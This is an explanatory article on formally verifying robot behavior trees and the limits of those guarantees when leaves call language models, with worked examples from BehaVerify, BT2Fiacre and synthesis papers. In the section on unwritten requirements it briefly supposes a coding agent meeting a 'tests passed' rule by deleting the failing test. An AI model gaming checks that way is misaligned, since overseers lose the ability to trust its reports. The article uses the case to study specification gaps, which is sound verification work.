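# Verifying behavior trees: what the robotics methods can and cannot guarantee for language-model agents

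## Behavior trees, temporal logic and language-model leaves

A behavior tree is a control program that repeatedly chooses an agent's next action as the agent operates. Game programmers developed the format for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists adopted it because it lets them write, test and reuse pieces of behavior separately. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes trees in self-driving trucks, industrial robot arms and a warehouse-picking contest. Some uses are dangerous, such as a mining robot mentioned in *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) that assembles explosive charges and places them in the rock face.

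To verify a behavior tree, researchers translate it into a mathematical model, search the model for violations of a formally written requirement, and attach runtime monitors, which are programs that compare the running system's events with such a requirement. They developed these methods mainly for trees whose leaves run ordinary control code. More recently, developers have begun to put large language models in the leaves. A proof about a whole tree depends on assumptions about its parts, so how much of the old assurance carries over depends on those assumptions and differs from method to method.

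### How a tree runs

A tree has a root at the top, inner nodes below it and leaves at the bottom. It executes in passes called ticks, each of which starts at the root and travels down to the leaves that the inner nodes select. Every node that receives the tick returns a status to its parent: Success if it has achieved its goal, Failure if it cannot, or Running if it is still working. A node runs only when it receives a tick, so the tree can interrupt an action by sending the tick elsewhere.

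A leaf is either a condition or an action. A condition checks whether something is true and returns Success or Failure. An action carries out a command and may return Success, Failure or Running.

The inner nodes hold the logic. A sequence ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running, and returns that status to its parent. It returns Success only when every child has succeeded. A fallback (called a "selector" in many libraries) stops at the first child that returns Success or Running, and fails only when every child has failed. A parallel node ticks all N of its children and succeeds once M of them succeed, where the designer sets M. It fails once N − M + 1 children have failed, because M successes are then impossible. Otherwise it returns Running. A decorator has a single child and changes the child's status or limits when it is ticked, for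 instance by no longer ticking it after a set number of failed attempts. Some of these details vary between libraries.

Colledanchise and Ögren illustrate the effect with a robot that must find a ball, approach it, grasp it and carry it to a bin. Each stage pairs a condition with the action that would make it true, such as Ball Found? with Find Ball and Ball Close? with Approach Ball. While the robot is on its way to the bin, another agent takes the ball out of its hand and leaves it on the floor. At the next tick, Ball Found? still succeeds because the ball is in view, but Ball Close? fails, so the tick goes to Approach Ball and Approach Bin stops. Because the tree rechecks the earlier conditions on every tick, the robot reacts without a separate rule for losing the ball. In a finite state machine, the older format for such programs, the designer would have to draw each of these jumps as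 a separate transition, up to n(n − 1) of them among n activities.

Some steps don't need to be rechecked once they finish. A node with memory records which children have finished and resumes at the child that was running. It clears the record when the node itself returns Success or Failure. With memory on its main sequence, the ball-carrying robot would keep walking to the bin even if it no longer held the ball. A designer can get the same behavior from a memoryless tree by adding conditions that read stored flags, so Colledanchise and Ögren regard memory as a notational convenience. Both designs store a record of finished steps, either in visible flags or hidden inside the node, and that record can go out of date.

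Ticks and statuses carry very little information, so nodes share everything else through the blackboard, a set of variables that they can read and write. One leaf can store a value there under an agreed name for another leaf to look up. Serbinowska and colleagues separate blackboard variables from environment variables, such as a drone's position, which the tree does not control directly. To simplify timing, they assume that the environment changes only between ticks and that every node returns at once, so a slow computation has to return Running until it finishes. A language model that needs several seconds to answer therefore fits this scheme only if its leaf keeps returning Running while the rest of the tree goes on checking.

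### Requirements about time

"The robot never drives with its arm extended" is a statement about a whole run. Temporal logics express such statements precisely. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula describes a single run as an infinite sequence of steps, and for a behavior tree one step is usually one tick. "Always p", written G p, means that p holds at every step. "Eventually p", or F p, means that p holds at some step, now or later. "p until q", or p U q, means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. The operators can be nested, so G F p means that p holds infinitely often. A system satisfies an LTL formula when every possible run does.

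Computation tree logic (CTL) describes how possible futures branch. Its formulas put a quantifier before each temporal operator, A for "on all continuations" and E for "on some continuation". For example, AG EF p means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to p. LTL cannot express this property. It guarantees that the system never enters a state from which p is unreachable, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the system will reach p.

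Requirements also differ in what would refute them. A safety property states that something bad never happens. Any violation shows after finitely many steps, and no later event can undo it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, because the good thing might still happen. "p until q" combines the two, since it requires that p not fail before q occurs, which is a safety property, and that q eventually occur, which is a liveness property. The distinction determines what a monitor can establish by watching a running system. The standard reason for requiring liveness as well as safety, given in RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties*, is that a system can easily satisfy a safety property by doing nothing.

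### Model checking, and two meanings of "it could go either way"

Model checking is an automatic search method dating from 1981. *Turing Lecture*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes a procedure that takes an abstract model of a system and a temporal-logic formula and determines whether the model satisfies the formula. If it does not, the procedure returns a counterexample, which is an execution that shows the fault. For a behavior tree, the model consists of the possible values of the blackboard and environment variables, their initial values, and the changes a tick can cause.

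Clarke's *Model Checking* describes the technique as one for systems that have finitely many states or a finite-state abstraction. In practice, a model of a robot therefore replaces camera images and joint angles with true-or-false variables, short lists of named values and bounded whole numbers. The proof covers the model, and it does not extend to a real environment that can do something the model leaves out.

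An example from Serbinowska and colleagues illustrates most of this. A drone sits on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal somewhere on it. At each tick until it reaches the goal, the drone moves north, south, east or west, with no rule for choosing. The checker finds that the drone does not reach its goal on every run, and gives a counterexample in which it shuttles north and south forever. From every state, however, some continuation does reach the goal.

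The drone's move is a nondeterministic choice, so the checker tries every option and assigns no probabilities. If the drone instead picked each direction at random with probability one quarter, the chance that it would follow the north-south pattern for ten ticks would be about one in a million, and it would eventually reach its goal with probability 1. In the nondeterministic model, the endless shuttle is still a counterexample because it is possible. Because the checker covers every choice, a safety property that it verifies holds whatever the probabilities are, even if they are unknown.

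People who run language models use "nondeterministic" in yet another sense, to describe a service that returns different answers to the same request. This fault has its own causes and can be fixed.

### Leaves that call a language model

In a language-model leaf, a large language model produces the action or the verdict. On a tick, ordinary code builds a prompt from the instruction and the current state, sends it to the model, and converts the reply into an action, a value on the blackboard, or a yes-or-no verdict.

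*Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) introduces Dendron, a Python library in which language models can run inside both action nodes and condition nodes. The action node reads a prompt from one blackboard entry, runs the model and writes the generated text to another entry. For a condition node, the designer supplies a question and a fixed list of answers. The model scores each answer, and a function written by the designer maps the most probable one to Success or Failure. One of Kelley's conditions detects the end of a chat by asking whether the user is saying goodbye, with yes and no as the permitted answers. It recognizes both "Goodbye" and "peace out!" Similarly, the robot system in *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) gives a vision-language model camera images from just before and just after an action, and the model judges whether, for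 example, the strawberry is in the blender.

One option for actions is to have the model choose from a menu, as in *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026). Each node lists the skills and objects that make sense at its stage, such as two kinds of grasp and two cubes. The model receives the instruction and the observed state as text, and for each field the system picks the candidate whose tokens have the highest average log-probability under the model. Separate code, not the model, decides whether the stage is complete by testing a postcondition, that is, whether the action had its intended effect. The tree moves forward only when this test passes.

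*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the model much more freedom. It places whole language-model agents under sequence, fallback and parallel nodes, and lets the agents add branches as they go. Each agent has a subgoal in plain language, such as finding and picking up the pudding, and samples its steps one at a time from the model. If the model generates "done", the node returns Success; if it generates "failure" or reaches its decision limit, the node returns Failure. On simulated household tasks, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the tree reached the goal 61% of the time, against 31% for a single agent without a tree. Both had a memory of where objects were. This is good evidence that the control structure helps a language model finish its tasks. However, the structure does not limit what an agent under one of those nodes might do, and the Success that a sequence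 node relies on is itself model output.

The model can also sit above the trees. In *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026), a language model on board a four-legged robot chooses among skills, each of which is a predefined behavior tree. While a physical skill runs, its guards (conditions such as the robot's location still being known) are checked again on every tick without another call to the model. Because the model cannot alter the guards, engineers can review and test the guard logic separately from the model.

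### What a fixed controller has that a language model lacks

From here on, "fixed controller" means this kind of reviewable logic, code whose command follows by a known rule from listed inputs. Fixed controllers can still be unreliable, since grippers slip and route planners fail. In Wake and Wagle's main series of simulated manipulation tests, 18 of 120 episodes failed, and they traced all 18 to the execution of physical skills and none to an invalid output from the model.

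The difference is what an engineer can specify about the leaf beforehand. In BehaVerify's input language, every action declares which variables it reads, which it writes and what values it may give them. Each part of that declaration is harder to write when the leaf is a language model.

Sampling is the best-known reason. A language model scores every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, from which a decoder usually draws the next token at random. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637 and denies the request with probability 0.019. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the distribution and increases the chance of a denial to 0.079, while lowering it to 0.5 reduces that chance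 to 0.001. A denial is still possible at the lower temperature, and in an agent the token may turn into a tool call, which can change the rest of the run.

At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, but identical requests often still get different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0, using a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ in their last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that this is enough to swap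 the two leading tokens when their scores are nearly equal. Thinking Machines also wrote routines that keep the order of additions constant, and with them all 1,000 replies were identical. The routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same workload in a separate test with a smaller model.

So an operator who controls the serving software can make a language model's replies repeatable, but this is less useful than it seems. An engineer can read a fixed controller's rule and predict what it will do on an input that nobody has tried. A repeatable language model gives the same reply to the same text, but an engineer can infer little from that about its reply to slightly different text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares the two kinds of variation at temperature 0. The model gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs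 when the input was repeated exactly, and in 57% when it was changed slightly. Wake and Wagle found the same sensitivity when they changed only the order of the candidates in their menus. Reordering altered the choice in 46 of 120 saved robot states, and the number of correct decisions ranged from 90 to 113 over seven orderings. Those 120 states repeat a few descriptions many times, so 46 in 120 is not a rate to expect elsewhere. The result does show that a model's choice can depend on a detail that no one would think to declare as an input.

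A language-model leaf's action depends on many inputs. In ReAcTree, an agent node's next step depends on its prompt, its subgoal and the full record of its earlier observations and actions. Hydari and Iqbal also list retrieved documents, stored memories and the available tools. Two ticks with identical blackboard values can therefore lead to different actions, even if the model is deterministic.

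A language model also has far more possible outputs than the drone, which had four moves. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different texts of twenty tokens. Ordinary code has to parse the text into an action, and a designer can narrow the possibilities at that point with a menu, a list of permitted answers or a rule that rejects everything else.

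A leaf contract states the limits on what a leaf may read, write, do and return. For a fixed controller, the contract summarizes the code, so anyone can check one against the other. That check isn't possible when a language model is prompted to follow a contract, so the limits are dependable only where something outside the model enforces them.

### A coding agent as a running example

An invented coding agent, one that repairs a program and releases it to users, will serve to compare the methods. Its tree is small:

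```
Fallback (no memory)
├── Sequence
│   ├── TestsPassed?
│   ├── Approved?
│   └── Deploy
└── Sequence
    ├── EditCode     (language model)
    └── RunTests
```

`TestsPassed?` reads a test result from the blackboard. `Approved?` checks whether a human reviewer has signed off, and `Deploy` releases the current code. In the other sequence, `EditCode` changes the program, and `RunTests` runs the test suite and writes the result to the blackboard.

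EditCode is the language-model leaf. It receives the task description, the source files and the output of the last test run as text, and it returns an edit to the files. The other four leaves run ordinary code.

The requirement is that the agent deploys code only if the latest version of that code has passed the tests. As a formula:

G (Deploy acts → the current version has passed the tests)

This is a safety property because releasing a single untested version violates it permanently. An agent that edits forever and releases nothing still satisfies it, so the agent's owner would also want a liveness property, such as a requirement that the agent eventually deploy a repaired version.

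## How a behavior tree is translated and model-checked

To check a requirement like the one on the coding agent's releases, an engineer gives a model checker the tree, a model of each leaf, a model of the environment and the formula. Software can translate the inner nodes automatically because they follow fixed rules. BehaVerify, the verification tool of Serbinowska and colleagues, has done this since its first version in 2022. A leaf can contain any code, so a person often has to describe what it may do. For example, they might describe EditCode as a leaf that produces a new version of the program and then returns Success or Failure. The environment model might allow the reviewer to give or withdraw approval between any two ticks. The checker then returns a proof or a counterexample, which may not apply to the real system if these descriptions are inaccurate.

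### Trees as temporal-logic formulas

*A Framework for Formal Verification of Behavior Trees With Linear Temporal Logic* (Biggar and Zamani, 2020) expresses the tree itself as an LTL formula. It proves that the checking algorithm is sound, so the algorithm never approves a tree that violates the requirement, provided the action models are correct. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) extends the method to a wider class of controllers that includes behavior trees.

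The method needs one formula for each action. The formula must hold on every sequence of states that can follow when the tree selects the action, so it may allow more than the action really does, but never less. For a drone's Land action, the formula states that the drone is on the ground at the next step and that its position relative to the goal has not changed. The leaves' return conditions determine in which states the tree selects which action. Together they give a formula for the whole tree:

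Ψ = (S₁ ∧ φ₁) ∨ (S₂ ∧ φ₂) ∨ … ∨ (Sₙ ∧ φₙ)

Here Sᵢ is true in the states where the tree selects action i, and φᵢ is that action's formula. The engineer adds the initial conditions and rules about the world, such as "a storm never follows calm weather directly". Standard LTL software then checks whether every run that obeys the initial conditions, the world rules and Ψ at every step also satisfies the requirement. Every variable is either true or false, so a battery with four levels needs four variables and a rule that exactly one of them is true.

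Biggar and colleagues use the example of a solar-powered drone that has to photograph a location after receiving its coordinates. The drone must be on the ground if its battery is empty, and either on the ground or at high altitude during a storm. Their initial design checked the weather before the battery. The checker found a safety fault in which the drone, with a low battery in windy weather, climbed to avoid the weather and its battery died at high altitude. When they moved the battery check to the front, the checker found a liveness fault. A low battery made the drone land, after which it never took off again and never took its photograph. The design passed only after they added an action that makes the drone take off again.

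The proof that the drone eventually gets its photograph also depends on the world rules, which state that the weather eventually turns calm, the light eventually becomes bright and a goal eventually arrives. No design could pass in permanent darkness, because the camera's formula guarantees a photograph only in bright light. Liveness proofs commonly need such assumptions, and someone has to judge whether the real environment meets them.

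### Replacing a subtree without repeating the proof

Engineers edit trees constantly, so a method is of limited use if every edit requires a new proof. Biggar and colleagues prove that any test that guarantees a safe swap of one action has an exact counterpart for subtrees, so swapping a whole subtree is no harder to justify than swapping a single action.

They also give such a test, which requires that the new part's formula imply the old part's and that the new part return Success and Failure in exactly the same states as the old one. The matching return values ensure that the tree selects all its other actions in the same states as before, and the implication ensures that whatever follows the new part was already possible under the old model. The new tree therefore satisfies every requirement that the old one did, including any not yet written.

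The whole tree must pass a full check once before later changes can be checked locally, so verifying the parts separately is not enough. A change to two distant leaves requires checking the smallest subtree that contains both, which may be the entire tree. The test can also reject a harmless change, because an edit may alter a subtree's return values without breaking the requirement that matters. The theory leaves out parallel nodes and decorators, and it covers only controllers that choose from the current state, without memory.

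It is hard to show that a language-model leaf meets either part of the test. Suppose EditCode replaces a script that, according to its formula, changes only one configuration file. File permissions can guarantee the same of EditCode, but a prompt cannot. The return values are harder to match because the theory treats a leaf's status as a function of the current state, whereas a sampled model may return Success in a state and Failure when that state recurs. If the model also reads a record of its earlier steps, that record must count as part of the state.

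### BehaVerify's input language

BehaVerify takes one text file that contains the tree, its variables, the environment and the requirements. *On Behavior Trees and their Verification*, a Vanderbilt thesis, calls the combination of a tree and its environment a stateful behavior tree. The drone on the 20-by-20 grid, from the previous section, has this tree:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── NeedNew?
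│   └── NewGoal
└── NextAct
```

The blackboard holds two variables: `act`, the chosen direction, and `new`, a flag that requests a new goal. The environment holds the coordinates of the drone and the goal. `NeedNew?` succeeds if the drone is at its goal. `NewGoal` sets the flag, clears the direction and returns Running. `NextAct` clears the flag, sets `act` to north, south, east or west, and returns Success. The file lists all four directions as possible results, and BehaVerify treats such a list as a nondeterministic choice. Between ticks, the environment moves the drone one cell in the chosen direction unless a wall is in the way. If the flag is set, the environment also picks any cell as the new goal.

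BehaVerify accepts unbounded integers and real numbers, but its built-in verification modes work only if every variable has finitely many values. To check a model with unbounded variables, a user has to run other commands in nuXmv, the model checker that BehaVerify uses, and these do not support CTL.

Serbinowska and colleagues can use the same file to generate a Python program that runs the tree, and they have run such programs on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. Generating the model and the program from one file removes the risk that an engineer writes two slightly different trees. The engineer still has to replace the simulated environment with function calls to the real robot, and the proof does not cover those calls.

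### One tick as one step

The naive encoding follows the tick from node to node, and each node visit is one step. The model has a counter for the active node and a status variable for every leaf. Two ticks of the drone's small tree take 15 steps. A tree with 100 nodes can need more than 100 steps for a single tick, so counterexamples become long and the checker has many intermediate states to explore.

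BehaVerify's default encoding, which Serbinowska and colleagues call fastforwarding, turns a whole tick into one step. To do this, it has to calculate what the tree will have done by the end of the tick. A variable may change several times on the way, so the encoding gives it a numbered version, or stage, for each node that could change it. For the drone, with `atGoal` standing for "the drone and the goal are in the same cell", the stages are:

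```
new₁ = True   if atGoal, otherwise new₀
new₂ = new₁   if atGoal, otherwise False
act₁ = none   if atGoal, otherwise act₀
act₂ = act₁   if atGoal, otherwise choice
```

Stage 0 is a variable's value at the start of the tick, stage 1 its value once the tick has passed `NewGoal`, and stage 2 its value once the tick has passed `NextAct`. If the tick skips a node, the variable keeps its previous value. The only free element is `choice`, which can be any of the four directions. Everything else, including the status of every node, follows from the values at the start of the tick, so the checker can substitute the formulas where it needs them instead of storing the results.

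Compressing a model can hide behavior, so fastforwarding needs a justification. Within a tick, each node runs at most once, in an order the tree fixes, and the environment does not change. A tick is therefore a loop-free calculation, of a kind that compilers have long rewritten using numbered versions of variables. Serbinowska and colleagues define a tree's meaning by its states at the boundaries between ticks, and fastforwarding constructs exactly the transitions between those states. The two descriptions are bisimilar, meaning that every step in one has a matching step in the other, and the resulting states match in the same way. They therefore satisfy the same LTL and CTL formulas.

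In a requirement, "at the next step" refers to the next tick, not the next node. A requirement about a value in the middle of a tick has to specify the stage, and BehaVerify has notation for this.

The argument depends on the environment not changing during a tick. If a sensor reading changes between one node and the next, the real tree can take a path that is not in the model. Such a change is much more likely when a leaf blocks the tree for several seconds while waiting for a language model.

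### Checking the wandering drone

In CTL, the claim that the drone always eventually reaches its goal is AG AF atGoal. The leading AG is needed because the drone starts at its goal, so AF atGoal alone would be true immediately. The claim that the drone can always reach its goal is AG EF atGoal.

A counterexample to AG AF must be an infinite run, which the checker reports as a finite beginning followed by a loop. For the north-south shuttle, the beginning could be a tick in which the drone, at (0, 0), requests a new goal and the environment picks (2, 3). The loop is then one move north to (0, 1) and one move back.

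A checker can establish AG EF by working backward. It starts with all the states in which the drone is at its goal, adds every state from which at least one choice leads into that set, and repeats until the set stops growing. Any two cells on the grid are at most 38 moves apart, so after 38 rounds the set contains all 160,000 arrangements of drone and goal. The checker handles these arrangements as sets, without listing them one at a time.

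A fairness assumption such as "the drone picks each direction infinitely often" is too weak to prove that the drone arrives, though an engineer may want to add one on the grounds that no real drone would shuttle forever. A drone that flies north, east, south and west in a repeating circuit picks every direction infinitely often but visits only four cells. The proof would need a much stronger assumption about how the drone chooses, or a different `NextAct`. The same two verdicts would apply if a language model chose among the four moves, since the model of `NextAct` contains no assumption about how the choice is made.

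### How far the encodings scale

Serbinowska and colleagues measured the effect of fastforwarding by running both encodings in BehaVerify on artificial binary trees with 11 to 2,055 nodes. They stopped any check that took longer than five minutes. The table gives average times over three runs, and the state counts are approximate.

| Nodes | CTL check, fastforwarding | CTL check, naive | LTL check, fastforwarding | LTL check, naive | Reachable states, fastforwarding | Reachable states, naive |
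|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 9 | 120 |
| 39 | 0.01 s | 0.14 s | 0.13 s | 0.56 s | 90 | 2,000 |
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s | 380 | 20,000 |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | timeout | 770 | 74,000 |
| 519 | 0.24 s | timeout | 13.62 s | timeout | 1,500 | timeout |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | timeout | 153.65 s | timeout | 6,100 | timeout |

For a tree of 263 nodes, fastforwarding made the CTL check almost 500 times as fast. The number of reachable states, those the system can enter, grew in proportion to the number of nodes under fastforwarding and roughly with its square under the naive encoding. Including unreachable states, the naive model of the 263-node tree has about 2 × 10⁶⁸ states and the fastforwarded model about 1,000. The tool and the checker were the same, so the encoding must account for the difference. Both encodings gave the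 same verdict whenever the naive check finished, which supports the soundness argument.

Under fastforwarding, the size of the state space depends on the variables and their ranges, not on the number of nodes, so the 2,055-node result is not a limit on the size of a practical tree. The trees behind that result have only a counter and a true-or-false variable on the blackboard, and their states multiply only because Serbinowska and colleagues tied the counter's range to the number of leaves. Their model of a survey drone in three-dimensional space has a tree of just over 30 nodes but roughly 7 million reachable states. For a language-model agent, the main difficulty is thus likely to be representing what the language model may write and the facts about it that the rest of the tree uses. For example, a model of a coding agent cannot include the source files as a variable, but it can include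 whether the current version has passed the tests.

### What other translations can express

Several other groups have built translators, and they differ mostly in how they treat time, parallel nodes and variables. Serbinowska and colleagues compare the main ones:

| Tool | Target formalism | CTL | Variables in requirements | True parallelism | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BehaVerify | nuXmv | yes | yes | no | with an added tick counter |
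| MoVe4BT | Timed CSP | no | no | yes | yes |
| BT2Fiacre | Fiacre | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BT2BIP | BIP | no | yes | yes | no |

BehaVerify's parallel nodes run their children in order within a tick, like the Python library it generates code for. A truly parallel model also covers the orders in which simultaneous actions can interleave. This matters if two leaves can write the same data, as when two coding agents edit one file at the same time. A proof from a model that always runs the leaves left to right doesn't rule out a fault that occurs only in another order.

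BT2Fiacre models time in the most detail. In *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, Ingrand (2025) translates every node into a small automaton in Fiacre, a modeling language with clocks. A parent ticks a child by writing to the child's record in a shared array, and later reads the child's status from the same record. In the version for model checking, a condition may return Success or Failure and an action may return any status, whatever the real code would do. A language-model leaf satisfies that assumption as long as the code around it always converts the model's reply into one of the permitted statuses.

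Ingrand tested the tool on a drone that surveys an area, using a model of 38 node automata and two variables. The checker took 76 minutes to build the set of about 49 million reachable states, then another four minutes to prove that the drone never flies above 6 meters. Using a clock that advances by one unit at each node, it also proved that the drone attempts to land within two units of a critical battery reading. For the behavior tree of Nav2, a widely used robot navigation package, the checker took more than an hour and a half to build a set of about 172 million states.

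The same Fiacre model can also run the robot in place of an ordinary behavior-tree library. Only the leaves change, where calls to real code replace the free choices. Every run of the executable version is also a possible run of the checked version, so the proved properties carry over. This assumes that the leaf code affects the modeled variables only in ways the model allows. Ingrand also notes that the method would work less well if a program modified the tree during execution. The agents in ReAcTree do this when they add branches, and each addition would require a new translation and check.

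Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the survey drone in BehaVerify and verified its height limit in 87 seconds. After they moved the tree's hidden memory into blackboard variables, the check took half a second. BT2Fiacre exceeded their five-minute limit on both versions. This is good evidence that BehaVerify is faster on trees of this kind, but the comparison is inexact because the two tools follow libraries in which the same node names have different meanings. The faster checks also revealed a battery fault that Ingrand's requirements had not covered.

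Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024) present BT2BIP in *Enabling Behaviour Tree Verification via a Translation to BIP*. It maps each tree node to a component and each edge to a set of permitted interactions between components, and they prove the translation correct. One example is a Mars rover that must protect its solar panels during storms. Ingrand rebuilt the rover in his own tool, as did Serbinowska and colleagues in theirs, and checks in all three tools showed that the rover can fail to protect itself. In BehaVerify's version, low power takes priority over hibernation. Because three separate translations gave the same result, a translation error is less likely to have produced the counterexample.

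MoVe4BT uses Timed CSP, a formal language for communicating processes with delays, and lets the user give each node a duration. In earlier tests by Serbinowska and colleagues, MoVe4BT was about a hundred times slower than BehaVerify on trees of 50 to 20,000 nodes. ArcadeBT translates the problem into constrained Horn clauses, rules of the form "if the system can be in this state and this condition holds, it can also be in that state". A solver then looks for a set of states that contains every starting state, obeys all the rules and excludes every forbidden state. This method suits safety properties and can work with numbers without listing their values. BTCompiler, from 2019, builds on the programming language OCaml and on Rocq, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

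### Building a tree from its requirements

Synthesis methods construct a tree that satisfies a requirement, rather than checking a finished tree. Colledanchise, Murray and Ögren did this in 2017 for a part of LTL. Their method could not express deadlines, because LTL can require that a robot eventually reach the charger but has no direct way to require that it do so within 30 seconds. *BT2Automata*, by Matheu, Puranic and colleagues (2025), adds timing by translating trees into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The translation supports both searching for violations and synthesizing controllers.

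*Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dong, Huang and Han, 2026) builds trees from requirements with explicit time limits. Signal Temporal Logic adds time intervals to the LTL operators. One requirement in the paper is that a drone must reach the valve within 35 seconds of a gas-leak alarm and then stay there for 10 seconds.

The method models the robot's movements as a finite graph that also tracks time. It adds a record of which tasks the robot has finished and how long the others have been waiting. The timers stop just past their deadlines, so the number of states stays finite. For every target, the algorithm calculates the shortest time to reach it from each point in the graph.

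The central step is to compute a winning set, which contains the states from which the robot can still meet all its requirements whatever the environment does. For most types of requirement, the algorithm starts with a set of candidate states and deletes those where a requirement has already failed or too little time remains. An action is safe if all its possible results lie inside the set, and the algorithm also deletes any state that has no safe action. Each deletion can leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats these checks until nothing changes. The finished tree selects only safe actions, gives priority to the one that brings the robot closest in time to its target, and makes the robot wait only if waiting keeps it inside the set.

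Dong and colleagues prove that every run of the finished tree satisfies the requirements, under four assumptions. The requirements must be achievable from the starting state, the robot must always have an action available, it must be able to stand still while time passes, and the environment must not block its movement forever. The proof also needs a list of every state each action can lead to. A language-model leaf would need such a list too, and each extra result on it can remove states from the winning set. If calling the model can lead to a forbidden state from every state, the tree may not call it from any winning state.

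Dong and colleagues simulated 30 scenarios, with ten randomized trials each. The average success rate was at least 96% in all five categories of scenario, and building a tree took about 12 seconds on average in the slowest category. In the scenario with the tightest deadlines, 1.1 times the length of the shortest path, the success rate was 86%. The theorem guarantees 100%, so in the failed trials either an assumption did not hold or the simulated system differed from the model. In a 192-second flight test, a real quadrotor met all six of its requirements. Near the end, a disturbance pushed it away from the valve, but it flew back and completed its 10 seconds there before the deadline.

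## Known failures of behavior-tree verification

The failed trials of Dong and colleagues show that a tree can fail to meet its requirements despite a proof. A proof covers one requirement and one model, and either can be wrong. Sometimes nobody wrote down the requirement that mattered. The model can be wrong because the library runs the tree by different rules than the model does, a leaf's code does something the model leaves out, or the world changes when the model assumes it can't. The checker may also run out of time without producing a result. The documented cases come mostly from researchers' own examples, so they show how these failures arise but not how often they happen on working robots.

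### A requirement that nobody wrote

Ingrand's survey drone has to land if its battery is critical and fly to a charging station if its battery is only low. This is the part of its tree that handles the battery, with simplified names:

```
ReactiveSequence
├── Sequence (memory)
│   ├── Fallback (memory)
│   │   ├── MeasureBattery
│   │   ├── NotCritical?
│   │   └── Land
│   ├── NotCritical?
│   └── Fallback (memory)
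│       ├── BatteryGood?
│       └── FlyToCharger
├── (localization check)
└── (survey flight)
```

A reactive sequence has no memory, so it starts from its first child on every tick. MeasureBattery reads the battery level, and a decorator converts its result to Failure so that the fallback always continues to the NotCritical? node.

Suppose MeasureBattery finds a low battery. Both copies of NotCritical? succeed, BatteryGood? fails, and FlyToCharger starts and returns Running. The sequence with memory records that it has reached its third child. During the flight, the battery drops to critical. On the next tick, the reactive sequence starts again from its first child, but that child is the sequence with memory, which resumes at its own third child, where FlyToCharger is still running. The tick never reaches MeasureBattery, NotCritical? or Land. The drone keeps flying with a critical battery,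 and the tree does not check the battery again until the flight ends.

Ingrand had correctly proved a formula stating that the drone tries to land when MeasureBattery has just run and the reading is critical. In the failing tick MeasureBattery does not run, so the formula holds even though the drone stays in the air. Serbinowska and colleagues found the fault in 2026 by adding a stricter requirement, that Land must be active whenever this part of the tree runs and the battery is critical. Ingrand's tool could have expressed the same requirement. They attribute the discovery to quick checks, which let them try more requirements.

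The obvious repair is to remove the memory so that the tree checks the battery on every tick. An assembly robot in *AS2FM* (2025), which did not notice when it dropped a block, needed the same change. But constant rechecking can cause a different fault, which *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (Biggar and Shames, 2024) calls chattering. In its example, a robot recharges whenever its battery falls to 10%. As soon as the level rises above 10%, the robot goes back to work, the battery drops to 10% again, and the robot returns to the charger. The battery never runs flat, so the robot would meet a safety requirement about battery level, but it gets very little done.

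Biggar and Shames propose an operator that reacts in one direction only, so a low battery interrupts the task, but a rising battery level does not interrupt recharging. The drone would need two of these operators, one inside the other. The check for a critical battery would have to be the outer one, so that it could interrupt the flight to the charger.

A language-model leaf makes this kind of failure more likely. Its calls can keep it Running for many ticks, and a node with memory skips its earlier checks meanwhile. People are also more likely to overlook a requirement, because a language model can reach a goal in ways that a fixed controller cannot. For example, the coding agent's requirement is that the latest version has passed the tests, and EditCode could satisfy it by deleting the failing test.

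### The library runs the tree by different rules

PyTrees, a Python library, and BehaviorTree.CPP, a C++ library, use the word "sequence" for different nodes. A plain PyTrees sequence starts from its first child on every tick, like a reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP, while a plain BehaviorTree.CPP sequence resumes at the running child. Copying Ingrand's drone into PyTrees name by name would therefore produce a tree that checks the battery on every tick. That tree would pass the battery requirement even though the real drone has the fault. Serbinowska and colleagues accounted for the difference when they rebuilt the drone, but they could produce only a close equivalent.

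Parallel nodes vary as well. When Serbinowska and colleagues published the first version of BehaVerify in 2022, they found at least three definitions in use:

| Definition | Succeeds when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| PyTrees | enough children have succeeded and none has failed | any child fails |
| All children required | every child has succeeded | any child fails |
| Threshold | M of the N children have succeeded | N − M + 1 children have failed |

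A parallel node with two children may need only one to succeed. If one succeeds and the other fails, the node returns Failure in PyTrees and Success under the threshold definition. The parent sends the tick to a different part of the tree in each case, so a proof based on one definition may not hold under the other.

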